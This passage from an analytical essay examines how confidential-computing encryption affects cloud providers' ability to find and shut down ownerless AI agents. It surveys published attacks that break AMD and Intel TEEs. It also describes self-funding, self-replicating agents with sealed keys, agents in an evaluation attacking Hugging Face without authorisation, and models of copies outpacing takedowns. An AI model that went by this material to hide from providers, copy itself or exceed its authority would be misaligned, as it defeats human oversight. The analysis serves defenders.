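Blocking the network stops an agent from sending messages, earning money or copying itself to another server. If the agent relies on a hosted model, it also can't work out its next step. An agent with its own model on a local GPU could keep running, but nothing it produced would leave the machine. Turning off the power stops the computation too and erases whatever was in memory.

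A provider acting on weak evidence therefore has reason to disconnect the machine from the network before turning it off. If the tenant turns out to be a hospital, the provider can restore the connection and the hospital's data will still be in memory, although the interruption may have done harm. If nobody gets in touch, the provider can turn the machine off later. The provider still can't read the encrypted contents, but the tenant, if there is one, can identify itself and explain what the machine was doing.

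*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers could also respond more gently, by slowing a customer's access or reducing its computing resources while they investigate, as banks sometimes hold a suspicious payment. Providers can do this with encrypted machines too, because these measures act on the hardware and the account.

Using these powers freely would mainly harm legitimate tenants. In the earlier example, a provider that disconnected every flagged machine would cut off about 500 legitimate tenants to stop nine or ten ownerless systems. If the machines were ordinary, the provider could first read their memory and clear many of those tenants without interrupting their work. If they were confidential, it would have to rely on the tenants' answers and on records that many kinds of customer could have produced.

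## Attacks that reopen encrypted machines

A provider that can't read a confidential machine could try to break its protection. Researchers have done this repeatedly, usually with access that a cloud provider already has. Some attacks require only control of the hypervisor or the server's firmware, while others require opening the server and attaching equipment to its memory. The type of access largely determines whether the chip maker will fix the flaw and whether a provider could use it to inspect a suspicious tenant.

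### Software attacks

AMD built SEV-SNP to withstand a malicious hypervisor, but three attacks published in 2026 defeat it with software alone.

In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde attack the Infinity Fabric, the network that carries memory traffic between the parts of an AMD processor. The host's software can change how this network routes traffic. Tom's Hardware explains that the secure processor sets up the page ownership table when the server boots, and that everything else depends on that table. The host redirects traffic, which causes the secure processor to initialise the system incorrectly, and can then read and write the victim's memory and forge attestation reports.

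*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack that shifts the pointer a program uses to keep track of its place in memory. Someone with privileged control of the host can use this to run their own code inside a confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). That code could read whatever the tenant's own programs can read.

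The third attack targets attestation. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a secret root seed R and the firmware version. For a single layer of firmware, the derivation looks roughly like this, where H is a one-way hash function:

S₂₅₅ = R, and S_v = H(S_{v+1})

The seed for version 24 is R hashed 231 times, and the seed for version 19 is R hashed 236 times. Firmware with the version 24 seed can hash it five more times to get the version 19 seed, but nobody can run the hash backwards. An attacker who breaks into version 19 therefore can't sign as version 24.

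The scheme fails if R leaks. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted R from EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with almost no technical detail. AMD had protected the chip's security fuses against reading but not properly against writing, which let them recover the seed. With it, they can forge a valid report for any firmware version, so installing an update doesn't restore trust in that chip's reports. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the server's firmware, and a cloud provider has both.

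Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan. AMD acknowledged the first flaw and issued a security brief in May 2026.

Side channels need similar access but reveal less. The host infers secrets from timing, cache use or repeated ciphertext without reading the memory directly. *Heracles*, described earlier, uses repeated ciphertext, and AMD's ciphertext hiding blocks attacks of this kind. TDXploit, cited in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), combines cache attacks on Intel's TDX with single-stepping, in which the host pauses the victim after each instruction. Side channels work best on small secrets that a program uses predictably, such as encryption keys.

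### The memory bus

Data travels between a processor and its memory modules over wires called the memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a module and its slot and can record or alter this traffic.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) used an interposer to learn which memory addresses a program protected by Intel's SGX was accessing. The paper listed a cloud provider's employees among the possible attackers. The method predates most of the products it now threatens. Such equipment was thought to cost around $170,000, but three attacks in 2025 used equipment that cost $1,000 or less.

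Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, followed BadRAM, an attack the KU Leuven team disclosed in 2024. Both rely on aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes. Battering RAM gets around them by creating the alias while the server is running, according to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, KU Leuven says. The attack works on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory, and SecurityWeek reports that it defeats SGX and SEV-SNP. On SGX, it gave the team unrestricted read and write access to protected memory.

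WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack that exploits the memory encryption's repeating ciphertext. An attacker who can work out which few values a block might hold can record the ciphertext for each one and later look up what the processor is reading. The researchers used this to extract a DDR4 server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, SecurityWeek reports.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory that current servers use. They built their interposer for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers. On the Intel server, which Intel's system rated as fully up to date, they recorded a single signing operation and recovered the key behind both SGX and TDX attestation. On the AMD server, they didn't extract the chip's attestation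 key, but they did extract signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext hiding didn't protect those keys, because it hides data from the hypervisor and not from someone monitoring the memory wires.

The attacker also has to control the server's operating system kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This requirement would stop a thief but not a cloud provider, which already controls the kernel. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier and about 15 according to another account. Either is short compared with the time needed to open a server and install the board.

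| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (2026) | Host software | AMD Zen 1 to 5 | Attacker's code runs inside the machine |
| Fabricked (2026) | Host software | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory read and written, attestation forged |
| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | Host software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan | Attestation forged for any firmware version |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory bus | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | SGX memory read and written, SEV-SNP bypassed |
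| WireTap (2025) | Memory bus and host software | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Attestation key stolen |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory bus and host software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Intel attestation key and AMD tenants' signing keys stolen |

### Why a stolen attestation key does more damage

A leaked 4 KB page of memory exposes a tiny part of one tenant's data, though that part could be important. A confidential machine with 64 GiB of memory has about 16.8 million such pages. A stolen attestation key also affects people who have never used the compromised server, because its holder can sign a false report that any software is running under full protection when it is running on an ordinary computer with none. Chuang and colleagues forged TDX reports in this way. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel chip cannot distinguish such a report from a real one.

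Someone with a stolen key could forge a report that meets every rule of the clinic's key server in the earlier example, include their own public key in it and receive the disk password. They would not need access to the server running the clinic's machine.

Stealing one key can do similar damage if many machines share it. Secret, a blockchain that runs private contracts inside SGX, gives all its nodes the same master key. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to take one node's private key, which let them obtain the master key and read contracts across the whole network.

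Revoking the compromised chip's certificate would limit the harm, but only after someone discovers that the key has been stolen. A tenant can also reject reports from all but particular chips in places it trusts. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects now do this.

### What this means for GPUs

TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation without breaking into a GPU. A GPU's report shows that some genuine GPU is in confidential mode. The user relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to check that this GPU is the one doing the work, and on the processor's attestation to show that the software is genuine. With a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications built on Phala's software, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while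 running without any protection.

A user in that position would be sending prompts to a machine whose operator could read them. This could happen even if the GPU's firewall and its encrypted link to the processor worked perfectly, because the attacker could bypass both.

Gu and colleagues also identify the confidential virtual machine as a weak point in NVIDIA's design. It holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU, so anyone who takes over the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. StackWarp and Fabricked therefore matter to tenants who use GPUs with AMD processors. An intruder inside the virtual machine could also try attacks designed for shared GPUs, such as cache side channels and code injection.

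Gu and colleagues also describe complexity as a weakness. NVIDIA added confidential mode to an existing system and kept it compatible with existing programs. Commands, memory transfers and error reports reach the GPU by separate routes, each with its own format and protection, which creates more places for mistakes. On one of these routes, the virtual machine may either sign or encrypt what it sends. Signing alone prevents the host from changing the data but not from reading it. The researchers reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

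Gu and colleagues expect that opening the GPU's package to probe its memory would often destroy the chip, making this a poor way to collect evidence.

### The makers' threat model

Intel and AMD don't treat the interposer attacks as flaws they need to fix. Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption offers only limited secrecy against someone with physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, and kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

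Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer Xeons, which helps against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM but wouldn't stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in chips already sold. The weakness exists because Intel gave up SGX's stronger original protection to increase the memory SGX could cover from 512 MB to 1 TB.

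The makers assume that the data centre will keep attackers away from the hardware. Large providers have guards, cameras and biometric locks, which are a strong defence against outsiders. But the provider, which the encryption is meant to shut out, employs the guards and has the easiest physical access to the server. NVIDIA's threat model does include an attacker who can tap the link between processor and GPU, so a confidential GPU server is protected against tapping on that link but not on the wires to its main memory.

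*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated post by an engineer who builds blockchain systems on TEEs, includes a defence of the technology by Dionna Glaze, who worked on it at Google. She says its purpose is to make "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". She rejects the idea that it can remove the need to trust the host, since no security layer has ever been unbreakable.

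Confidential computing shuts out a curious administrator with a login, as long as the firmware is current and nobody has found a new flaw, but it doesn't shut out the company that owns the data center if that company is willing to attack its own customers. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger ones in most of the marketing.

### Could providers or police use these attacks?

A provider that gets complaints about phishing messages from a confidential machine has a legitimate reason to inspect what is running there. It also controls the hardware and the host software, and published research describes several attacks it could use to see inside the machine.

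The first difficulty is timing, because on most servers a technician has to turn off the power before removing a memory module, which erases the memory the provider wants to read. Fabricked interferes with the way the server boots, and Shen and Qin's attack replaces firmware, so both also need a restart. The provider would have to prepare a server in advance and then get the suspect machine to start on it. A machine that loads its model and instructions from disk might do so normally after a forced restart, but if its disk key existed only in memory, the restart would erase the key and the machine could no longer read the disk. StackWarp could in principle work on a machine that is already running, but interfering with a running program can crash it.

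An interposer also captures much less than a memory snapshot would. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which means 16 channels, and the TEE.fail equipment monitors only one. Chuang and colleagues changed the host's operating system to route the data they wanted through that channel. Their method recovers values that an attacker can list in advance, which is why they recovered keys. It would be far less useful for reading an unknown page of instructions or a log of past messages. Battering RAM reads memory directly, but it works only with DDR4, and TDX servers use DDR5.

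Forged attestation looks more practical. Under attested key release, the provider knows the suspect machine's measurement because it supplied the boot files. With a stolen attestation key, it could impersonate the machine to the tenant's key server, collect the disk key and decrypt a copy of the disk, all without touching the suspect's server. The attack would fail if the key server accepted only specific chips, or if the disk key were sealed and no server held it. It would recover only what was on the disk, but for an AI system that could include the model, instructions and logs.

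The cost depends on the method. Reusable equipment worth $1,000 is a trivial expense for a provider, but labour and downtime are not. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged roughly 510 machines out of 10,000, nearly all of them innocent. If a technician needed four hours to prepare and inspect each one, the job would take about 2,040 hours, roughly a year's work. Every flagged machine would have to restart, and other tenants on the same servers would lose service too. That might be reasonable for one machine linked to a serious crime, but not for searching a whole data centre. Forged attestation would cost much less per machine because one stolen key works many times, but this also makes the method more dangerous, whoever uses it.

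Makers can also usually block software attacks with updates, so a provider that wanted to keep using one would have to leave its servers unpatched, exposing everyone else on them to the same flaw. Tenants who check firmware versions would notice, unless the provider forged those too. Physical attacks last longer because the affected chips can't be repaired, but a new generation of hardware could block them.

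A provider may not need any of these attacks. The same post argues that Google could put a backdoor in the boot firmware it supplies, whose source code it doesn't publish. Google could also use the configuration tables that the host gives a virtual machine at startup, which can contain code that the tenant's operating system runs with access to private memory. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced an attack of this second kind on SEV-SNP. The post doesn't claim that Google has done either. Either change would again take effect only when a machine starts, but it would require no soldering and involve far fewer people.

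Breaking into a confidential machine on suspicion would be hard for a provider to reconcile with a contractual promise like Amazon's not to access customers' content without consent. The provider could more easily justify cutting off the account, which its terms plainly allow. A court order might provide a legal basis for an attack, but countries differ on whether a court can make a provider defeat its own product's security, and the law is often unsettled.

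The post suggests that secret legal demands are easier to use than interposers. Its example is US national security letters, which come with a gag order, and it says over 11,000 were issued in 2023. The post describes these letters as demands for records, so they would suit the account and payment data that a provider already holds, but a provider can't hand over memory that it can't decrypt. The post adds that Intel and AMD might be forced to surrender keys for individual chips, but calls this speculative because it depends on the makers keeping copies.

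Other tenants would have reason to object even if the target were an AI system that nobody owned. The hospital on the next server bought the same protection, and it would learn that the provider can remove it and has done so. The practice would be hard to keep secret. The post calls an interposer attack "loud" because people have to obtain the equipment, install it and retrieve the data, and any of them might talk. Glaze makes a similar point about business incentives, arguing that one whistleblower could destroy a provider's reputation with all its customers.

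An investigator who keeps a flaw secret to use it also leaves it for criminals and foreign governments to exploit. A police force that held a working Intel attestation key would have to guard it extremely well, because a thief could use it to impersonate protected machines at any provider whose customers trust Intel's chips.

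## What the encryption costs a search for ownerless AI

The known AI agents whose keys no person holds are public experiments that their makers wanted people to notice. They show what an encrypted machine can hide from its operators and what an agent running inside one still needs from outside it.

### Agents with sealed keys

An agent named TEE_HEE went live on the social network X on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Members of Nous Research, an AI developer, built it with members of Teleport and Flashbots, which work on blockchain software. They wanted to solve the problem that followers of a supposedly independent AI account can't tell whether a person is writing its posts, and a developer who promises to forget the password can't prove they have done so.

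Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how software in a confidential virtual machine, running on Intel's TDX, took over the accounts:

1. The developers gave the software the password to an email account with no recovery options. The software replaced it with a new password that never left the machine.
2. The software logged in to X, changed that password too and linked the account to the email address. It then removed the phone number and connected apps and ended all other logins.
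3. It generated the private key to an Ethereum wallet inside the machine.
4. The chip signed an attestation report containing the name of the X account. Anyone could compare the report with the published code and confirm that the program requested it only after changing the password.

If the encryption held, neither the developers nor the host could now post as TEE_HEE or spend its money. But the agent depended on other people for nearly everything else. It sent its prompts to OpenRouter, which passes them on to hosted models, and it needed X to keep its account open. It ran on a single machine, which Nous Research says the team could unplug. Phala adds that the agent's configuration file contained API keys, which are passwords for using other companies' services. Someone outside the machine had presumably supplied those keys and could cancel them.

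The developers also set the secrecy to end seven days after launch, when the machine was due to print the account's credentials to a log so that a human administrator could recover the account. It is unclear whether this happened on schedule, or when the agent stopped running. *TEE.CEO*, a write-up of a project from a 2024 hackathon in Bangkok, mentions another agent running "alongside tee_hee_he", which suggests that TEE_HEE was still online later that year. In *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, a writer who signs as Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User claims that after someone reported the account, X suspended it for six days. This is uncorroborated, and the post promotes the writer's own token.

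The same post announces a rival agent, Brick, that avoids X by publishing its messages as Ethereum transactions. According to the post, Brick could be silenced by a shutdown of its virtual machine, an empty wallet, or a failure of the whole Ethereum network. Brick ran in an AWS Nitro Enclave, so AWS could have shut down the virtual machine at any time.

Spore.fun, launched by a team at Phala on 25 December 2024, went further by letting agents earn money and reproduce. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it over the following months in *Spore in the Wild*, using X posts, blockchain records and interviews with two of its developers. Each agent kept its X credentials and cryptocurrency wallet key inside a TEE. It issued a meme coin, a token whose value rests mainly on attention, and used the proceeds to pay for computing on Phala's servers. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent created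 a child with its own wallet, its own coin and slightly altered settings. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to delete itself.

The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet, and its later fate is unclear. No authority had tried to shut the others down. Automated traders had watched the public wallets that paid for each launch and bought up the new coins as soon as they appeared, which left the descendants without money. Enthusiasm for meme coins also faded.

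The developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect new agents from the traders, although Phala advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". Hu and Rong report that the developers also had a kill switch for every agent. X also had power over the agents, because it limits how often accounts can post and requires a verified phone number from users of its developer tools.

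*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, which shares an author with the case study, cites Spore.fun as evidence that self-funding agents already exist on infrastructure that nobody can switch off. The case study supports only the self-funding claim. The agents ran on one company's servers, and people at that company could stop them. Spore.fun and TEE_HEE both had owners, although those owners deliberately gave up access to the keys.

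The unauthorised actions disclosed in 2026 were taken by agents that had an owner. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the attack, the agents set up a message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. The attack wound down after many of their runs terminated on 12 July. OpenAI had not authorised the attack, but it held the agents' records and could answer for their actions.

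None of these cases is known to have involved an escaped AI system renting confidential machines for itself. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., June 2026) reported that there were no confirmed cases of AI loss of control on which to test its detection methods, though researchers had documented hundreds of lesser incidents, such as AI systems deceiving their users. The lack of a confirmed escape is only partly reassuring, because a system that hid successfully wouldn't appear in anyone's records.

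### Searching 100,000 tenants

There are no real cases to measure, so this example uses invented numbers to illustrate what a search would lose to encryption. Suppose a provider has 100,000 GPU tenants, of which 20 are ownerless AI systems. The provider first screens every tenant's metadata, which catches 90% of the ownerless systems and wrongly flags 1% of the other tenants. It then scans the memory of the flagged machines. The scan recognises 95% of the ownerless systems it examines and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other tenants it examines.

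| Stage | Ownerless systems | Other tenants | Share that is ownerless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| After the metadata screen | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| After the memory scan | About 17 | About 1 | About 94% |

If every tenant uses a confidential machine, the provider can't run the scan and is left with about 1,018 suspects. Only about one in 57 of them is an ownerless system.

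Writing the same calculation as odds shows how much each stage contributes:

final odds = starting odds × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) × (0.95 ÷ 0.001)

In this example, the starting odds that a given tenant is ownerless are about 1 to 5,000. The metadata screen multiplies them by 90, to about 1 to 56. The memory scan, which is the stronger evidence, multiplies them by another 950, to about 17 to 1.

The loss of the scan also changes when it is reasonable to act. Let H be the harm prevented by shutting down one ownerless system, and c the harm of wrongly shutting down one legitimate tenant. Shutting down everyone on the list does more good than harm if:

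- with the scan, 17H > 1c
- without the scan, 18H > 1,000c

H can be as small as a seventeenth of c with the scan, but has to be about 56 times c without it. A provider could probably justify shutting down everything on the longer list to stop a system that was attacking hospitals, but not to stop one that was posting spam.

The scan's false alarm rate is the most optimistic assumption in the example. Because memory doesn't show whether anyone is responsible for a system, a legitimate tenant running a similar agent might be mistaken for an ownerless system at both stages. If the scan wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate suspects, the final list would contain 17 ownerless systems and about 50 other tenants, so about one in four matches would be correct. If it wrongly flagged half of them, the list would contain about 500 other tenants and the scan would hardly have helped. How much encryption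 hinders the search therefore depends on how well a memory scan could have distinguished ownerless systems from legitimate tenants.

How much encryption hinders the search also depends on how many legitimate tenants use it. Suppose all 20 ownerless systems choose confidential machines but only 5% of legitimate tenants do. About 50 of the 1,000 legitimate suspects would then be unreadable. The provider could scan the other 950 and clear nearly all of them, leaving a list of about 68 unreadable machines, 18 of them ownerless. If half of the legitimate tenants used confidential machines, the list would grow to about 518. Choosing encryption is therefore a clue while few tenants use it, though a weak one against a tenant such as a hospital, which has ordinary reasons to encrypt, and it becomes less useful as confidential machines become common.

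### Copying against removal

A long investigation is more costly if the systems copy themselves in the meantime. Qu and colleagues expect a line of copies to survive while new ones outpace removals, λ_spawn > λ_takedown. A simple model shows how sensitive this condition is to delay. Let N be the number of live copies. Suppose each one makes a new copy every 10 days on average, and defenders remove each one after an average of T days:

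dN/dt = (1/10 − 1/T) × N

The table starts with 20 copies.

| Average time to removal (T) | New copies made by each copy | Change in the population | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | Halves every 18 hours | None |
| 7 days | 0.7 | Halves every 16 days | 1 or 2 |
| 10 days | 1 | Steady | 20 |
| 20 days | 2 | Doubles every 14 days | About 400 |

Encryption can lengthen T. A provider that can read a suspicious workload's memory might confirm its suspicion and act within 7 days. One that can't has to trace payments and wait for account holders to reply, which might take 20 days. These delays are invented, like the other numbers, but they fall on either side of the 10-day threshold, so the slower investigation would let the population grow instead of shrink.

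The model also assumes that defenders eventually find every copy, but the metadata screen in the earlier example misses one system in ten. If one new copy in ten stayed hidden for good, the population would double about once a month even if defenders removed all the others after an average of 7 days.

Nobody knows how quickly a real system could copy itself, but it would need money for each new machine. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also say that one model, MiniMax M2.5, costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent earning that much and running that model could save about $32 a week for a second copy. Spore.fun's surviving agent had enough in its wallet to run the same model for about 13 years, provided the money kept its value. Its wealth came from speculation, and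 Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most have only one way to earn.

Defenders can therefore also try to lower the spawn rate, using methods that don't require reading a machine's memory. If each agent copied itself only once every 20 days and defenders removed it after 20 days, the population would stop growing. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how automated customers acquire machines and making fully automated purchases harder. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* predicts that control will move to the services around an agent, such as companies that issue digital currencies and can freeze them.

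The provider can also remove most of the delay by suspending machines as soon as the screen flags them, which encryption doesn't prevent. A machine that is paused or cut off from the network can't make copies, so in the model it counts as removed even if the investigation takes several more weeks. If suspension came within a day on average, the part of the population that the screen can catch would halve every 18 hours.

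A narrower restriction, such as blocking large uploads, would harm legitimate tenants less but probably wouldn't prevent copying. A new copy can download a public model and needs only a small amount of data from its parent, such as keys, instructions and memories.

In the example, about 1,000 legitimate tenants would lose service so that the provider could stop 18 ownerless systems. If clearing each tenant took three days, they would lose about 3,000 machine-days in total. The provider would also have to repeat the screen to catch new copies. If the screen's errors were random, running it weekly would cause about 10,000 suspensions of legitimate machines over ten weeks, with some machines suspended more than once. If the errors depended on the kind of work a tenant does, the same thousand or so would be suspended each time, unless the provider kept a list of those it had cleared. If the provider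 could read the machines, it could scan the suspected ones while they kept running and suspend about 18.

### The evidence inside a stopped machine

Shutting down one copy of an ownerless AI stops only that copy, but reading it could help defenders find the rest. According to Qu and colleagues, a system that survives by copying itself has to pass on its keys, policies and memory to each new machine. Defenders who can read one copy might therefore find the addresses of related copies, the passwords to their accounts and the keys to shared wallets.

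This could make up for the copies that the metadata screen misses. Suppose each copy that defenders seize reveals which machine created it. A hidden copy makes a new copy every 10 days, and the screen can catch nine out of ten of those. On average, the hidden copy would create a detectable one after about 11 days, and defenders would seize that one about 7 days later. The hidden copy would then last around 18 days instead of indefinitely, and make about 1.8 copies. Averaged with the 0.7 made by each detectable copy, this gives:

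0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.81

If defenders can learn from a seized machine where its copy of the AI came from, each copy would leave fewer than one successor on average, and the population would die out. Without that clue, the same population doubles every month. If the seized machines are encrypted, defenders lose the clue unless they can find it elsewhere. A careful system could also remove the clue from an ordinary machine by deleting all records of where the system came from.

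Some of the same information exists outside the machine. The provider's network records may show which address contacted a new machine when it started, and anyone can follow payments on public blockchains. The traders who preyed on Spore.fun's young agents identified each new agent from its parent's wallet, even though the keys were sealed in a TEE. Hu and Rong used blockchain records to reconstruct the agents' lives from launch to extinction. But Spore.fun published what it was doing, and its developers gave interviews and shared data. A system trying to hide could pay for each copy from an unconnected wallet and route its traffic through a relay.

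Outside records are less useful for establishing who is responsible. Courts currently hold developers, deployers or operators liable for what AI software does. Qu and colleagues warn that this becomes harder as a system rewrites itself and creates offspring whose behaviour no longer resembles the original design. The original instructions and the logs of later changes would help to connect that behaviour to the design. If the disk key is sealed, a shutdown may make these records permanently unreadable, and the provider might never learn whether the system had an owner.

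A shutdown can also put money out of reach. Qu and colleagues propose that courts freeze or seize a harmful system's funds, which could compensate its victims. If the erased memory held the only copy of a wallet's key, nobody can move the money in that wallet. A currency issuer that can freeze tokens could stop other copies of the system from spending them, but many cryptocurrencies have no such issuer.

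Readable evidence doesn't guarantee quick answers either. METR's investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. They gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data was missing some of the communication related to the attack. This suggests that a provider reading the memory of a complex group of agents could easily need more than the 7 days in the example. Someone investigating a stopped confidential machine might have no transcripts to read.

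### Rare inspection and other hiding places

All of this assumes that providers would use their ability to read ordinary machines, which they seldom do now. Even Google's VM Threat Detection looks for cryptocurrency miners and malware, not AI systems. The second stage of the example search doesn't exist as a routine service, so a provider today would be left with about 1,018 suspects whether or not their machines were encrypted.

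An ownerless system can also run outside the large clouds. Hu and Rong describe markets where anyone, from a data centre operator to a person with spare equipment at home, can rent out computing power for cryptocurrency. A small host is unlikely to have the staff or software to inspect its customers. Bollinger and colleagues find that outsiders can observe the least when an agent runs entirely on local hardware. If the large clouds stopped offering confidential machines, some systems would move elsewhere and remain hidden.

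The encryption makes even less difference for an agent that relies on a hosted frontier model, because the agent has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a small number of companies. Those companies can read the prompts even if the agent's machine is encrypted, as TEE_HEE's was. Bollinger and colleagues call this dependence the most reliable structural point for detection at present. They rate monitoring the traffic to those companies from outside as moderately feasible and highly valuable.

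The encryption matters much more for an agent that runs a downloaded model on its own rented GPU. Such an agent also has fewer places to run, since large models need expensive GPUs that most homes and many small hosts don't have. Making it harder to run on the large clouds could slow the agent's copying, even if it didn't stop it. In the growth model, slowing the copying enough would make the number of copies shrink.

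Providers could also inspect far more often in an emergency. If an AI system were spreading between data centres and doing serious damage, they would have strong reasons to read every ordinary machine they could, and governments might order them to. They could skip the metadata screen and scan all 100,000 tenants in the example, which would find 19 of the 20 ownerless systems and raise about 100 false alarms. The scan might also be more accurate than usual, because defenders who knew which model had escaped could search for it specifically. But the scan could not reach a system on a confidential machine.

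This reply is convincing only if providers already have a tested scanner that can recognise the model, including in GPU memory, and the legal authority to use it. If they began preparing only when the emergency started, the copies would multiply in the meantime. With a doubling time of 14 days, 20 copies would become about 1,800 in three months.

For now, encryption hinders the search little, because a provider with no suitable scanner loses almost nothing when a tenant turns encryption on. It would hinder the search more if providers built such scanners and confidential machines became common, because providers then couldn't use the scanners on most of their tenants.

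Even in that case, a provider could respond to an emergency without decrypting anything. It could refuse to start new confidential machines and give existing tenants a deadline to identify themselves or move to ordinary machines. A provider with 100,000 tenants would have to deal with 5,000 of them if 5% used confidential machines, or with all 100,000 if every tenant did. In the latter case, it would be asking hospitals and banks to give up their protection while a hostile AI system was breaking into computers.

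## The privacy and security case for keeping providers out

Hospitals and banks that moved back to ordinary machines would expose their data to several threats. The provider's staff could read the machines' memory, and so could anyone who broke into the hypervisor. Another tenant on the same server might gain access, and a government could order the provider to hand over any data it can read. Confidential computing protects against some of these threats better than others.

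### Dishonest staff

An administrator of the host can alter a tenant's machine before it starts and read its memory while it runs. ANSSI considers confidential computing the only commercially available hardware-based protection against this. A provider can also restrict what its employees can do, as Amazon does with Nitro. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that outsiders can find such restrictions hard to verify. Amazon had an outside firm review its claims about Nitro.

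Employees of large technology companies sometimes steal. In 2026 the US Justice Department announced the conviction of a former Google engineer for economic espionage and theft of confidential AI technology. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for the field, cites the case. The engineer stole from his employer, though, so the case is only indirect evidence that cloud staff would read a tenant's memory. Encrypting memory also would not stop an employee from copying files that their job already allows them to open.

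### Break-ins from outside and from next door

Someone who takes over the hypervisor gets the provider's access to every tenant on that server. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns the hypervisor maker VMware, fixed flaws that let an administrator of one virtual machine break out into the host. Broadcom said it had information suggesting that attackers were already using the flaws.

Remote intruders are probably the threat that confidential computing handles best. They can't solder an interposer into the server, so cheap physical attacks matter much less than they do when the provider is the attacker. A provider that is on the tenant's side will also install firmware updates promptly.

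A tenant that only selects the "confidential" option gets some protection, but its software may not be ready for a hostile host. ANSSI points out that operating systems normally trust their hardware, whereas a confidential machine has to treat every interrupt and all device data from the host as a possible attack.

The case for confidential computing is weaker when the threat is a neighbouring tenant. ANSSI thinks the ordinary separation between virtual machines should be adequate against neighbours, and recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer to make escapes and side-channel attacks harder. Data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted, so memory encryption can't remove every side channel between tenants. A tenant worried mainly about its neighbours could rent a whole server instead.

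### Governments that compel a provider

The US government can require a provider to disclose customer data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the provider keeps them. Congress added this rule in March 2018 through the CLOUD Act (U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, 2021). The rule applies when another part of the same law requires disclosure, for example through a warrant.

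The rule grew out of a dispute with Microsoft over emails it stored in Ireland. After an appeals court sided with Microsoft, Justice Department lawyers Wall, Blanco and colleagues asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, whether a US provider had to obey a warrant for emails it had chosen to store abroad, but Congress answered the question before the court did.

Storing data in Europe therefore doesn't put it beyond the reach of a US order if a US company controls it. Encrypting it might, because the section doesn't require providers to decrypt data. A provider that holds only ciphertext may be able to hand over only ciphertext, although other laws may let a court demand more help. The provider would still have to hand over account and payment records.

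Courts can also order providers to hand over AI conversations. In a copyright lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, which it had because it stores what its users write. A service that never had the chats in readable form and kept no copy would have had nothing useful to produce.

The protection is much less certain against a government determined to get in. Chip makers exclude attackers who can coerce them from their threat models, and a government could also pressure the provider to use one of the attacks described earlier. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing alone doesn't satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud providers. That section covers protection from non-European law and sets conditions on where a provider is based and who owns it. So for France's most sensitive data, encrypting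 memory on an American cloud doesn't replace the need for a provider outside American control.

### European rules on data transfers and monitoring

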